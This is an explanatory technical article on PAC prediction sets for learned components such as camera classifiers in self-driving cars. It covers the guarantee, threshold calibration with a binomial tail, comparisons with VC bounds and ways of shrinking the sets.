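# PAC prediction sets for verifying learned components

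## What a PAC prediction set promises about a learned component

A learned component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing by hand. It returns one output for each input. A PAC prediction set replaces that output with a set of outputs, guaranteed with high confidence to omit the correct output on no more than a chosen fraction of future inputs. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from learning theory. The method requires a sample of labelled examples but no knowledge of the component's internals, so it works for a large neural network as well as for a straight-line fit. Researchers have applied it to image classifiers, object trackers and learned models of how a robot moves.

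### Why one label and a probability are not enough

Suppose a network in a car labels images from the forward camera as clear road, pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle, and for one image it returns "clear road" with probability 0.90. That number comes from the network's last step, the softmax, which exponentiates one raw value per label and divides each result by their total. The outputs are positive and add up to one whatever the raw values are, so they look like probabilities even if they do not match how often the labels are correct. To decide whether the car may rely on the label, someone needs to know how often the road is not clear when the network returns 0.90, which could be one time in ten or one in three.

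The probability a deep network gives its prediction is usually too high. In *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) call these confidence estimates "notoriously unreliable", even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data and nobody is trying to fool the network. They attribute this to overfitting. Training raises the probability of the correct labels in the training data, and in a large network it can raise that probability well beyond what the accuracy on new images justifies. A common repair, temperature scaling, adjusts all the probabilities with a single number fitted on separate data. Park and colleagues point out that the adjusted probabilities are better but still have no theoretical guarantee.

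A single label can also hide that the correct answer was a close second. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 12* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, shows a photograph of a plunger that a network labels "toilet seat", with probabilities of 0.5 for toilet seat, 0.4 for plunger and 0.1 for cat.

### The set and its guarantee

A prediction set is a function C that maps each input x to a set C(x) of possible outputs. The basic construction scores each output by the negative natural logarithm of its probability under the network, so a high score means a poor fit. The set contains every output whose score is at most a threshold T. For the plunger photograph, the scores are 0.69 for toilet seat, 0.92 for plunger and 2.30 for cat. With T = 0.8, the set contains only the toilet seat. With T = 1.05, it also contains the plunger, and with T = 3, it contains the cat as well.

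A miss occurs when the true output lies outside the set. The method uses one value of T for all inputs and chooses it by counting misses on a calibration set of n labelled examples not used in training. For the car, these are n road images with labels that people have checked. Beforehand, the user chooses the error level ε, which is the largest acceptable miss rate on future inputs. The user also chooses the failure probability δ, which is the largest acceptable probability, over the draw of the calibration set, that the miss rate will exceed ε.

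Write D for the distribution that produces pairs (x, y) of an image and its correct label, and Z for the calibration set. The basic guarantee assumes that the n examples in Z and all future examples are independent draws from D, an assumption that statisticians abbreviate to i.i.d. Then the PAC guarantee is

Pr over Z { Pr over (x, y) { y ∉ C(x) } ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − δ

or, in words: with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the miss rate on new data is at most ε.

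The inner probability is over future images, with T now a constant in the car's software. It is the long-run fraction of images for which C(x) lacks the right label, an ordinary error rate that nobody can observe exactly. Keeping this rate below ε is the "approximately correct" part.

The outer probability is over calibration samples. Another month of driving would have produced a different Z, and so a different T and a different miss rate. Sometimes a sample contains too many easy images, so T comes out too low and the miss rate rises above ε. The guarantee limits the chance of drawing such a sample to at most δ, which is the "probably" in PAC. Park and colleagues used n = 20,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001 in their experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With these values, the chance of drawing a calibration sample that leads to misses on more than one photograph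 in a hundred is at most one in 100,000.

δ bounds how often the procedure that builds prediction sets produces one that exceeds the error level. It is not the probability that the particular set in the car does so, because that set's miss rate is fixed once the calibration data are collected.

The error level is an average over inputs. A set that misses 1 percent of the time overall may miss 0.5 percent of daytime images and 5 percent of night images, if one image in nine is taken at night. A guarantee for each individual image would be much better, but Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that any method that keeps its error level ε for every single input, whatever the distribution, must return nearly useless sets wherever inputs never repeat exactly. Camera images in effect never do. If the output is a number, the set has infinite length with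 probability at least 1 − ε. If the output is a label, the set contains on average at least a fraction 1 − ε of all possible labels.

### One calibration set, or the average over many

Standard conformal prediction, the better-known way of building such sets, comes with a weaker promise, the marginal guarantee:

Pr over Z and (x, y) together { y ∉ C(x) } ≤ ε

The marginal guarantee uses a single probability over both the calibration data and the new input, which the University of Pennsylvania lecture describes as combining ε and δ. It bounds the miss rate averaged over all the calibration sets that one might have drawn, but the person who signs off the car has only one calibration set and would like to know the miss rate for that set.

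Vovk's experiment with a spam filter gives some idea of how far apart the two are in practice. He calibrated the filter on 999 messages for a marginal error level of 5 percent, tested it on another 1,000, and repeated this with eight random splits of the data. The error rates ranged from 4.1 to 7.7 percent and averaged 5.75 percent. Some of that spread is noise, because 1,000 test messages can estimate a rate only to within about 1.4 percentage points either way, and the filter's training was also random.

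His theory shows that part of the spread must be real. For n = 999, a target miss rate of 5 percent and scores without ties, the exact formula gives a true miss rate above 5 percent for about 48 percent of calibration samples. With δ = 0.05, the same set has a PAC guarantee at an error level of about 6.2 percent. For a PAC guarantee at 5 percent, the threshold may leave only 38 of the 999 calibration examples outside their sets, compared with 49 under the marginal rule.

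A set with a PAC guarantee has an average miss rate of at most ε + δ, because the rare calibration samples that violate the ε bound can add at most δ to the average. Converting a marginal guarantee into a PAC guarantee gives a much weaker bound. A marginal level of 5 percent alone implies only that the miss rate reaches 10 percent for at most half of all calibration samples.

The marginal guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. This is a weaker assumption than independence. The guarantee also holds for small samples, and Vovk concedes that it may have to suffice when there is little data. But for a component that will run for years on a single calibration, the PAC guarantee is the relevant one for verification.

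### What "verified" can mean

In formal methods, verification means proof. When a sound verifier confirms a property, that property is proven for every input in a stated region. For example, it might prove that changing each pixel of a given image by up to two brightness levels never turns the image's label from "pedestrian" into "clear road". This worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on how inputs are distributed. But the property must be stated mathematically, and nobody has done that for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

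Verification can also mean bounding how often a component fails. In a holdout test, engineers run the finished component on fresh labelled images, count the wrong labels, and compute an upper limit on the true error rate. That limit may be unacceptably high.

The user first chooses how often a prediction set must contain the true answer, and the procedure then enlarges the network's outputs until they meet that rate. This guarantee holds whether the network is excellent or hopeless, so it is not by itself evidence that the network is good.

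The formulas for the holdout test and the prediction set look nearly the same, so confusion was perhaps to be expected. In Vovk's comparison, the bound for the holdout test contains the number of errors the tester counted, while his own contains roughly the number the user decided in advance to allow. Coppola and Mazo (2025) say in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that three 2024 papers on the safety of control systems (by Chilakamarri and colleagues, Lin and Bansal, and Vincent and colleagues) mistook the guarantee of a prediction set for a bound on the rate of unsafe behaviour.

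The counterexample needs only two calibration runs of a system, each of which ends either safe or unsafe. If both runs are unsafe, the prediction set for the next run contains both outcomes; otherwise it contains only "safe". Suppose that 60 percent of all runs are unsafe, and that the user asked for ε = 0.5 with a confidence 1 − δ of 0.25. Both demands are very lax, but 0.25 is the highest confidence this rule can guarantee at that error level. With probability 0.36, both calibration runs are unsafe and the set always contains the next outcome. Since 0.36 is more than 0.25, the guarantee holds. In the other 64 percent of cases, the set contains only "safe", and anyone who concludes from it that at most half of all runs are unsafe is wrong. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not bound the rate of unsafe runs.

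### Why size is the real problem

The counterexample works because a set that contains every label cannot miss. Raising T until every label enters every set makes the miss rate zero for any network, distribution and calibration sample, so the PAC guarantee holds for every ε and δ. The car's software then receives "clear road, pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle" for every image, which gives it no information about what the camera saw. Vovk mentions another version that returns all the labels with probability 1 − ε and the empty set otherwise. It misses with probability exactly ε on every input, without using the image.

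The task is therefore to make the sets as small as possible while the guarantee still holds. Park and colleagues measure size by the number of labels for classification and by the length of the interval when the output is a number. Set size also reflects the quality of the component. In their ImageNet experiment, the sets were substantially larger for photographs that the network had labelled wrongly than for those it had labelled correctly, as a user would hope. They also give the example of a self-driving car that predicts the path of a pedestrian and avoids every path in the set. The car can pass if the set is a narrow strip but has to stop if it covers the whole street, even though both sets may satisfy the guarantee with the same ε and δ.

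When no label scores at or below T, the prediction set is empty and always misses the true label. This happens precisely when the network spreads its probability over many labels. In one of the eight splits of the spam experiment, 2.7 percent of the test messages received an empty set. A system that uses prediction sets needs a rule for handling empty ones.

### From machine parts to neural networks

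The mathematics behind PAC prediction sets is older than machine learning. Walter Shewhart, a quality-control specialist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted a way to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts, and in 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks supplied one. It uses the smallest and largest values in a measured sample of parts as limits. In an example from the biographical article *Wilks, S. S.* (Mosteller, 1968), a sample of 10 gives a probability of 0.62 that at least 80 percent of the population lies between the limits. In PAC terms, n = 10, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.38. The result holds for any continuous distribution. These "tolerance limits" locate a stated fraction of the population, whereas an ordinary confidence interval locates a parameter such as the mean (*Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, "Wilks, Samuel Stanley", 2008).

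Statisticians also distinguished the two guarantees long before conformal prediction existed. Proschan compares intervals that contain a given proportion of the population on average with intervals that contain at least that proportion a stated share of the time.

The name came later, from computer science. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper *A Theory of the Learnable* requires a learning algorithm to return, with high probability over its random examples, a rule with a small error rate. In 2012 Vovk showed that conformal sets built with a separate calibration set already satisfy a guarantee of this form, and that it can be derived by applying Wilks's limits to scores instead of machine parts. He called this property training-conditional validity.

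Park and colleagues brought the idea to deep networks in 2020. They treated choosing T as a learning problem with one parameter, gave an explicit algorithm for it, and combined it with temperature scaling to get smaller sets. They note that their bound is equivalent to Vovk's, though showing this takes some work. In his lecture slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning PAC Conformal Prediction*, first author Sangdon Park credits Vovk with the original proof and presents the 2020 paper as a learning-theoretic interpretation of it.

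## Building the set by choosing one threshold

Park and colleagues take a finished network and fit one more number, the threshold T, to a calibration set. Engineers train the network on one dataset and may then adjust its probabilities by temperature scaling on a second. The calibration set is a third dataset, which nobody may use before the network is final. Otherwise the network would depend on the calibration images, and the proof below would fail.

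With f(y | x) for the probability that the network gives to output y on input x, the set of outputs that score at most T is

C_T(x) = { y : −ln f(y | x) ≤ T }

The set C_T(x) contains every output with a probability of at least e^−T. With T = 3, for example, it contains every label with a probability of at least about 0.05. Raising T can only add outputs, so if T ≤ T′, then C_T(x) is a subset of C_T′(x) for every input x. The smallest valid T therefore gives the smallest set for every input, and the algorithm can minimise T without measuring set sizes.

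Two later papers, *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) and *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), apply the threshold to the probability itself. Their threshold equals e^−T, so they look for the largest valid value, whereas the 2020 paper looks for the smallest, and both approaches produce the same sets.

If the output is a number, such as the distance to the car ahead, the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and f is the density of the normal distribution with these parameters. The score of y is then (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ln(σ√(2π)), and the outputs that score at most T form the interval

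μ ± σ √( 2 (T − ln(σ√(2π))) )

With T = 2 and an estimated distance of 20 metres, the interval runs from 19.06 to 20.94 metres when σ = 0.5 and from 18.24 to 21.76 when σ = 2. As σ grows further, the interval shrinks. At σ = 2.9 it runs from 19.48 to 20.52, and at σ = 3 the density is below e^−2 everywhere, so the set is empty. The PAC guarantee still holds, because its error bound already includes the misses these sets cause. But a planner that treats a short interval as a sign of a precise estimate would badly misjudge such cases.

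### Reducing the set to a yes-or-no rule

The true output of calibration example i has the score s_i = −ln f(y_i | x_i). Park and colleagues define a binary classifier M_T that takes a score s and returns 1 if s ≤ T and 0 otherwise. An output belongs to C_T(x) exactly when M_T returns 1 for its score.

Every calibration example pairs an input with its true output, so the correct answer for every s_i is 1. M_T makes an error when it returns 0 for the score of a true output, which is also when the prediction set C_T misses that output. The error rate of M_T on true pairs therefore equals the miss rate of C_T, for every T and every distribution. The problem now involves only the n scores and the threshold T, without the images and labels.

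The University of Pennsylvania lecture shows this with five labelled photographs placed along a line by the probability of their true label. Two of the five fall below a cut-off of 0.5 (T = 0.69), one falls below 0.3 (T = 1.20), and none fall below 0.05 (T = 3.00).

This classification problem is unusual because it has no negative examples. Ordinary training minimises errors, but here an infinite T would make no errors. Park and colleagues therefore minimise T instead, while allowing the set to miss at most k of the n calibration examples.

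M_T classifies pairs of an input and an output by their score, not inputs as safe or dangerous. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 both for a photograph of a child in the road and for one of an empty road. Both true pairs then score 0.22, and M_T treats them identically. For the photograph of the child, M_T may return 1 for both "pedestrian" and "clear road", and then both labels enter the set. This is not an error of M_T, because its error rate counts only true outputs. If that rate is 1 percent, then 1 percent of true labels score too high to enter their sets, which does not imply that anything in the car recognises 99 percent of dangerous scenes.

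### How many misses to allow

The natural choice would be to let the set miss a fraction ε of the calibration examples, for instance 5 of 100 when ε = 0.05. This does not work. The true miss rate would then exceed ε for more than half of all calibration samples, since the observed fraction falls below the true one about as often as above it. The number of permitted misses k has to be lower, and how much lower depends on δ. Park and colleagues take the largest k for which

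Σ (from i = 0 to k) (n choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n − i) < δ

Here (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i examples out of n. The sum, called a binomial tail, is the probability of at most k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability ε. The complete procedure is short:

1. Compute the score of the true output for each of the n calibration examples.
2. Starting at k = 0, add up the terms of the sum, and keep the last k for which the total is still below δ.
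3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and set T to the (k + 1)th.

At most k scores then lie above T, and these are the calibration misses. Any lower T would add at least one more miss. The sum depends only on n, ε, δ and k, so the user can calculate k before collecting any images.

The computation takes little time, but a naive program can overflow. For n = 20,000 and k = 142, the binomial coefficient is about 10^365, and standard floating-point arithmetic can't represent numbers above about 10^308, so Park and colleagues compute the terms as logarithms. Once T is fixed, the car needs only one comparison per label to build the set for a new image.

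### An example with 100 images

Suppose the team that builds the car's classifier has 100 calibration images and wants ε = δ = 0.05. The binomial tail is 0.006 for k = 0, 0.037 for k = 1 and 0.118 for k = 2. The largest k with a tail below 0.05 is 1, so the set may miss one calibration image and T is the second-highest score.

Suppose also that the six highest scores among the 100 are 4.71, 3.22, 2.66, 2.41, 2.30 and 2.12. Then T = 3.22, which corresponds to a probability of 0.04. The only calibration miss is the image that scored 4.71, whose true label had a probability of 0.009 under the network.

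For a new image, the network returns 0.90 for clear road, 0.06 for pedestrian, 0.03 for vehicle and 0.01 for cyclist. The scores are 0.11, 2.81, 3.51 and 4.61. The first two are below the threshold of 3.22, so the planner receives the set {clear road, pedestrian}, whereas it would have driven on if it had received only the top label.

The table shows how the result for this image depends on k. The third column gives the probability, over calibration samples of 100 images, that the rule produces a miss rate above 5 percent.

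| Misses allowed (k) | T | Probability of a miss rate above 5 percent | Set for the new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.71 | 0.006 | all four labels |
| 1 | 3.22 | 0.037 | clear road, pedestrian |
| 2 | 2.66 | 0.118 | clear road |
| 5 | 2.12 | 0.616 | clear road |

Permitting a second miss would have removed "pedestrian" from the set. The k = 5 row is the natural choice described above, and its guarantee fails for 62 percent of calibration samples.

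### Why the binomial tail bounds the failure probability

The proof compares the chosen T with an unknown threshold T*, which a fraction ε of all future true scores exceed. For now, assume that the scores have a continuous distribution, so that T* exists. A threshold has a miss rate above ε exactly when it is below T*, so the procedure fails exactly when it chooses T < T*.

By construction, at most k calibration scores lie above T. A failure requires T < T*, in which case every score above T* is also above T. A failure can therefore happen only if at most k calibration scores lie above T*.

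T* depends on the network and the distribution D but not on the calibration set, so each calibration score lands above T* with probability ε, independently of the others. The probability that exactly i of the n scores land above T* is therefore (n choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n − i). Summing this from i = 0 to k gives the binomial tail, which is the probability that at most k scores land above T*. The procedure chose k to keep this sum below δ, which completes the proof.

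In the example, about 5 of the 100 scores should lie above T*. The threshold is too low only if at most one score does, which happens in 3.7 percent of samples.

Conversely, if at most k scores lie above T*, the (k + 1)th highest score is below T* and the procedure fails. Without ties, the binomial tail is therefore exactly the failure probability, so no tighter analysis could justify a larger k for this rule.

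The proof assumes that the network does not depend on the calibration set, that the examples are independent, and that future inputs come from the same distribution. It does not use the number of labels, the image size or the number of weights. The same formula therefore applies to a network with millions of weights, because the calibration data are used only to choose T.

Lee and colleagues give a still shorter proof, which also explains why searching for T doesn't weaken the guarantee. Normally, testing a thousand candidates at level δ and keeping one that passes gives a much higher chance than δ of keeping a bad one. In their version, the thresholds come from a finite grid. The highest threshold on the grid whose miss rate is above ε misses no more calibration examples than any lower threshold, so if any bad threshold passes the test of "at most k misses", this one passes too. The search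 can therefore accept a bad threshold only if this one fixed threshold passes by luck, which has probability at most δ.

A user may raise T after calibration, for example to be more cautious at night, and keep the guarantee, because a higher T cannot increase the miss rate. The guarantee no longer holds if the user lowers T.

In the 2021 paper, Park and colleagues restate the procedure using the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, a standard bound on a failure rate that is also used in holdout tests. For a fixed set that misses k of n examples, the limit is the smallest rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer misses is at most δ. The algorithm picks the smallest T whose upper limit is no more than ε. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 2.95 percent after no misses, 4.66 percent after one and 6.16 percent after two, so one miss is again the most that keeps the limit under 5 percent.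 Because k must be a whole number, the team gets a slightly stronger guarantee than it asked for, 4.66 percent instead of 5 percent.

### Ties

The proof assumed that no two true scores are equal. In practice, scores can be equal if, for example, a program rounds probabilities to two decimals or the network returns exactly 1 for many labels. Park and colleagues handle ties by lowering k until the (k + 1)th score is strictly below the kth. This corrects the count of misses without changing T, because tied examples share one score. If the two highest scores in the example were both 3.22, T would still be 3.22 and the set would miss no calibration image.

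In an appendix they also suggest a slightly larger T when scores tie. This is unnecessary with the rule "score at most T", since outputs that score exactly T are already in the set. The proof needs only a small change to handle ties. Let T* be the lowest threshold with a miss rate of at most ε, and count the calibration scores at or above T*. Each score is in that range with probability at least ε, so a count of k or fewer is no more likely than it would be if the probability were exactly ε. Ties can therefore make the sets larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

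Writing "less than T" instead of "at most T" in the code can break the guarantee, because the set then misses every true output that scores exactly T. Without ties, this makes no difference because a new score almost never equals T. But if rounding gives 10 percent of all true outputs the score T, the miss rate is at least 10 percent, whatever ε the user chose.

### When the calibration set is too small

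For k = 0 the binomial tail is (1 − ε)^n. If this is not below δ, no k qualifies and the calibration set cannot support any finite threshold. In that case, the 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues, and Park's lecture slides *PAC Conformal Prediction* all make the prediction set include every possible output for every input. With this convention the guarantee holds for any n, even n = 0, but an engineer should treat such a result as a sign that more data is needed.

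k = 0 qualifies when (1 − ε)^n < δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, the smallest such n is 59. The University of Pennsylvania lecture uses the bound (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−nε) to derive a simpler condition, n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε, which gives 60. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, the exact condition gives 1,146 and the simpler one gives 1,152.

Making δ very small requires relatively few extra examples. At ε = 0.01, going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.00001 makes the failure probability 5,000 times smaller and raises the minimum from 299 examples to 1,146. Reducing ε requires many more, because n grows in proportion to 1/ε. Someone who needs a miss rate of one in 10,000 with δ = 0.05 has to label almost 30,000 images before a finite threshold exists.

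The minimum number of calibration examples is rarely enough. With k = 0, T is the highest calibration score, so a single image can make it far too high. Suppose one of 59 images shows a clear road, but an annotator has labeled it "cyclist", and the network gives that label a probability of one in a million. Then T = 13.8, and nearly every set includes nearly every label. With k = 1, which needs at least 93 examples, the procedure can leave that label out of the image's set and use the next-highest score as T.

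More data also allow a larger fraction of misses:

| ε | δ | n | Largest k | k/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 93 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 124 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 999 | 38 | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,146 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 5,000 | 22 | 0.44% |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 20,000 | 142 | 0.71% |

The last two rows match experiments by Park and colleagues: 5,000 simulated runs of a two-legged running robot, and 20,000 ImageNet photographs.

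Keeping k/n below ε provides the required confidence but makes the sets larger. Without ties, the score of a new example is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks among the calibration scores, and the set misses the example if its score ranks in the top k + 1. The miss rate averaged over calibration samples is therefore (k + 1)/(n + 1). For the team with 100 images, this is about 2 percent. They were willing to accept 5 percent, so their sets are larger than necessary if T* were known. With 20,000 photographs and ε = 0.01, the average is 0.71 percent. Park and colleagues measured miss rates of 0.66 and 0.61 percent on test photographs for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two older image classifiers, roughly matching the formula.

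On one of two small regression datasets, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they also report a measured miss rate of 12.5 percent, above the 10 percent limit. They attribute this to the fairly large δ, but noise in a small test set could produce the same figure, and one experiment cannot tell the two apart. In any case, a δ of 0.05 permits one bad threshold in twenty, so a company that calibrates hundreds of components at that level should expect to ship some with bad thresholds.

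### Comparison with the VC bound

Learning theory already had a general tool for this kind of problem. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For the family M_T it is 1. Moving T can give a single score either label, but with two different scores no T can accept the higher one and reject the lower. The standard VC bound then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold T satisfies

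miss rate ≤ observed miss fraction + √( (ln(2n) + 1 + ln(4/δ)) / n )

To use the VC bound, one subtracts the square root from ε and allows at most the remaining fraction of misses on the calibration set. Park and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with n = 20,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001. The square root is then about 0.035, so the permitted fraction is negative and no threshold is valid, not even one with zero calibration misses. The binomial tail allows 142 misses on the same data. When they relaxed ε and δ enough for the VC bound to give valid sets, the binomial version still gave much smaller ones.

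For k = 0, the VC bound requires n ≥ (ln(2n) + 1 + ln(4/δ))/ε² samples, while the direct bound requires far fewer, n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

| ε | δ | n for k = 0, binomial tail | n for k = 0, VC bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 59 | about 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,146 | about 271,000 |

The factor 1/ε² arises because the VC bound uses the same correction for every miss rate, so the correction has to be large enough for a miss rate near one half, where the observed fraction of misses fluctuates most. The fraction fluctuates far less when misses are rare. If the true miss rate is 1 percent, the observed fraction among 20,000 examples has a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, and the VC correction is 50 times that. The binomial tail uses the actual distribution of the count at rate ε, so it needs a smaller correction when ε is small.

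This is one of the cruder formulas in VC theory. Park and colleagues note that learning theory also has bounds in which n grows roughly as 1/ε when there are zero observed errors. These bounds are designed for families of classifiers so complicated that nobody can compute the failure probability directly, whereas for a single threshold on a line we can compute it by adding k + 1 terms.

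## Making the set as small as the guarantee allows

For a given score, the lowest valid threshold T gives the smallest set for every input. A different score may give much smaller sets with the same ε, δ and calibration data.

### One interval or two

Suppose a person walks towards a warehouse robot and is equally likely to step aside to the left or to the right. Two seconds later, the person is on average 2 metres to one side of the robot's path, and the position on each side follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The shortest single interval that contains the position 95 percent of the time runs from 2.49 metres on the left to 2.49 metres on the right, a length of 4.99 metres. Two intervals, one around each peak, also contain it 95 percent of the time, but their total length is only 2.35 metres. A robot that avoids the single interval has to stop, while one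 that avoids the two intervals can drive straight on through the 2.8-metre gap between them.

If the network returns a normal distribution, no choice of T produces the two intervals, because the outputs that score at most T always form a single interval. The same algorithm can exclude the unlikely outputs in the middle if the network instead returns a density with two peaks. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) measures the extra length of a single interval on an artificial task with two equal peaks at every input and a target miss rate of 20 percent. Two methods that return a single interval produced average lengths of 4.82 and 4.67, and sets made of the highest-density regions were significantly smaller.

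If the network's probabilities were exactly right, the log-probability score would give the smallest average set size of any score at a given miss rate. Every label inside the sets would be more probable than every label outside, so swapping a label inside for one outside would lower the coverage. *PAC-Bayes Generalization Certificates for Learned Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Sharma, Veer and colleagues, 2023) cites this result for classification. It also describes another score, which adds up the probabilities of all labels at least as likely as the given label. This score produces larger sets on average, but their size adapts to the difficulty of the input.

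Real networks are not exactly right, and nobody can find the smallest set for an unknown distribution. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets* that a method that works for every distribution can achieve the smallest volume only in a trivial way. For instance, a thousand calibration examples look the same whether they come from a normal distribution or from a list of a million points drawn from it. The set of those million points has length zero and contains every output from the list, but it would almost always miss an output from the normal distribution. *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (2025) similarly proves that no interval that is valid for every distribution has the shortest mean length. Anyone who claims that a set is minimal therefore has to name the family of sets it was compared with.

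### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling raises each probability to a power τ and divides by the total, so that the results again add up to one:

f_τ(y | x) = f(y | x)^τ / Σ f(y′ | x)^τ

The sum runs over all labels y′. A τ below 1 flattens the probabilities, which helps correct an overconfident network. Park and colleagues choose the τ that maximizes the probability of the correct labels in a second dataset.

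It isn't obvious that this can change the prediction sets, since the order of the labels for any one image stays the same. But T applies to all images at once, and the order of labels across images can change. Park and colleagues show this with two inputs and three labels. The network gives input A the probabilities 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and input B the probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Any cut-off low enough to admit B's second label also admits all three labels of A, for a total of five. With τ = 0.2, A's probabilities stay the same and B's become 0.55, 0.45 and 0. A cut-off of 0.4 now gives B its two plausible labels and A none. Any τ below 0.63 reverses the order in this way. (The paper describes τ as "very large" at this point, but in its own formula only a small τ flattens.)

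The set for A is now empty and cannot contain the true label, so calibration will accept this threshold only if inputs like A are rare. Whether rescaling helps depends on the network. In the 2020 experiments, it made the sets smaller for AlexNet and larger for GoogLeNet, and Park and colleagues advise considering both the original and rescaled probabilities. With only two labels, rescaling has no effect because the rescaled probability is an increasing function of the original one, so the same sets remain available.

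Using a more accurate network is a more reliable way to shrink the prediction sets. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet mislabelled 47.83, 29.41 and 21.34 percent of the test photographs, and their sets got smaller in the same order.

### A tighter bound and more calibration data

For a fixed score, the set's remaining excess size comes from the safety margin between k/n and ε. Replacing the VC bound with the binomial tail removes most of this margin. Sharma and colleagues compare their method with a shortcut from Vovk's 2012 paper, which sets the marginal error level to ε − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With n = 999 and ε = δ = 0.05, this formula allows 10 calibration misses, while the binomial tail allows 38. The binomial tail is exact when no scores tie, so only more data can reduce the margin further.

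The reduction in set size depends on the tails of the score distribution. The table assumes normally distributed errors, intervals of constant width and ε = δ = 0.05. It compares the interval at the average miss rate with the ideal interval, which misses exactly 5 percent.

| n | k | Average miss rate | Extra length over the ideal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 22% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 19% |
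| 500 | 16 | 3.4% | 8% |
| 999 | 38 | 3.9% | 5% |

Beyond a thousand examples, more calibration data can shorten these intervals by at most about 5 percent. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) proves a general bound of this kind for standard conformal intervals around a fixed prediction, with the excess length going to zero as the calibration set grows. The paper then changes the training step to select the prediction function with the shortest intervals. After the first few hundred examples, improving the network or the score is usually more useful than labelling more data.

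### Tuning the score without losing the guarantee

The guarantee requires that the score does not depend on the calibration data, so an engineer who tries several scores on the calibration set and keeps the one that gives the smallest sets breaks the guarantee. In the extreme case, a score memorises the calibration set, returning 0 for each of the n calibration pairs and 1,000 for everything else. With T = 0 there are no calibration misses and the sets are tiny, but every new input gets an empty set, so the true miss rate is 100 percent. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) restricts its family of sets for this reason.

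A search over a moderate number of scores can also invalidate the guarantee. If 100 scores each have a 5 percent chance of getting a threshold that is too low, and these failures are independent, there is a 99.4 percent chance that at least one fails. Choosing the score with the smallest sets favors these failures, because a threshold that is too low makes sets smaller. The search over T is safe only because its sets are nested, and sets from different scores usually aren't.

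The simplest repair is to split the data, tuning the score on one part and choosing T on the other. If the team with 999 examples keeps 500 for calibration, the intervals become about 3 percent longer, according to the table, so the split is worthwhile if the new score shortens them by more than that. An even split does not work for a team with 100 examples at ε = δ = 0.05, because it leaves 50 for calibration and a finite threshold requires at least 59.

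The alternative is a bound that covers all candidates at once. The engineer fixes M scores in advance, calibrates each one at failure probability δ/M, and keeps whichever gives the smallest sets. The chance that any of the M thresholds is too low is then at most δ. With 999 examples and ε = δ = 0.05, the number of permitted misses falls from 38 for one candidate to 32 for 10 and 28 for 100. Using 10 candidates therefore lowers the permitted miss rate about as much as giving up half the data.

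This doesn't work for a neural network score with continuous weights, which has infinitely many candidates. Sharma and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound instead. They draw the score's parameters at random from a distribution Q, which they may tune on the calibration data, and compare Q with a distribution P fixed beforehand. If they calibrate every score at marginal error level a, then with probability at least 1 − δ all choices of Q satisfy

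kl( (⌊(n + 1)a⌋ − 1)/(n − 1) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(B/δ) ) / (n − 1)

L(Q) is the miss rate averaged over Q, and B is a correction that grows roughly as √n. KL(Q ‖ P) measures how far Q has moved from P, and kl is the same measure for two coins with the given probabilities. The user sets a below ε, which lets Q move a limited distance from P. The resulting PAC guarantee keeps the average miss rate of scores drawn from Q below ε, but a particular score can still have a miss rate above ε.

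Sharma and colleagues report smaller sets than those from learned scores calibrated with the shortcut formula, especially when data are scarce. That is a weak baseline because the formula permits so few misses. They acknowledge a gap between their bound and Vovk's exact one, and their best results come from a hybrid that first uses part of the data to tune P. For most teams, splitting the data and using the binomial tail is simpler and gives a guarantee for the score they actually use.

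The risk of overfitting is greatest for predictions over many time steps, where the score must weigh errors at each step. Pang and Margellos write in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* that existing methods either overfit small datasets or need too much computation over long horizons.

### The experiments of 2020

Park and colleagues tested their method on a classifier, an object tracker and a model of robot motion, all with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001. In each case they also removed individual parts of the method to see what each contributed. They plotted the median, smallest and largest set sizes for the classifier and the robot model but did not report the values, so only the direction of the effects is clear.

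The experiment used ResNet, which chooses among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and 20,000 calibration photographs. Temperature scaling made the largest sets noticeably smaller. Lowering ε made the sets grow much faster than lowering δ did.

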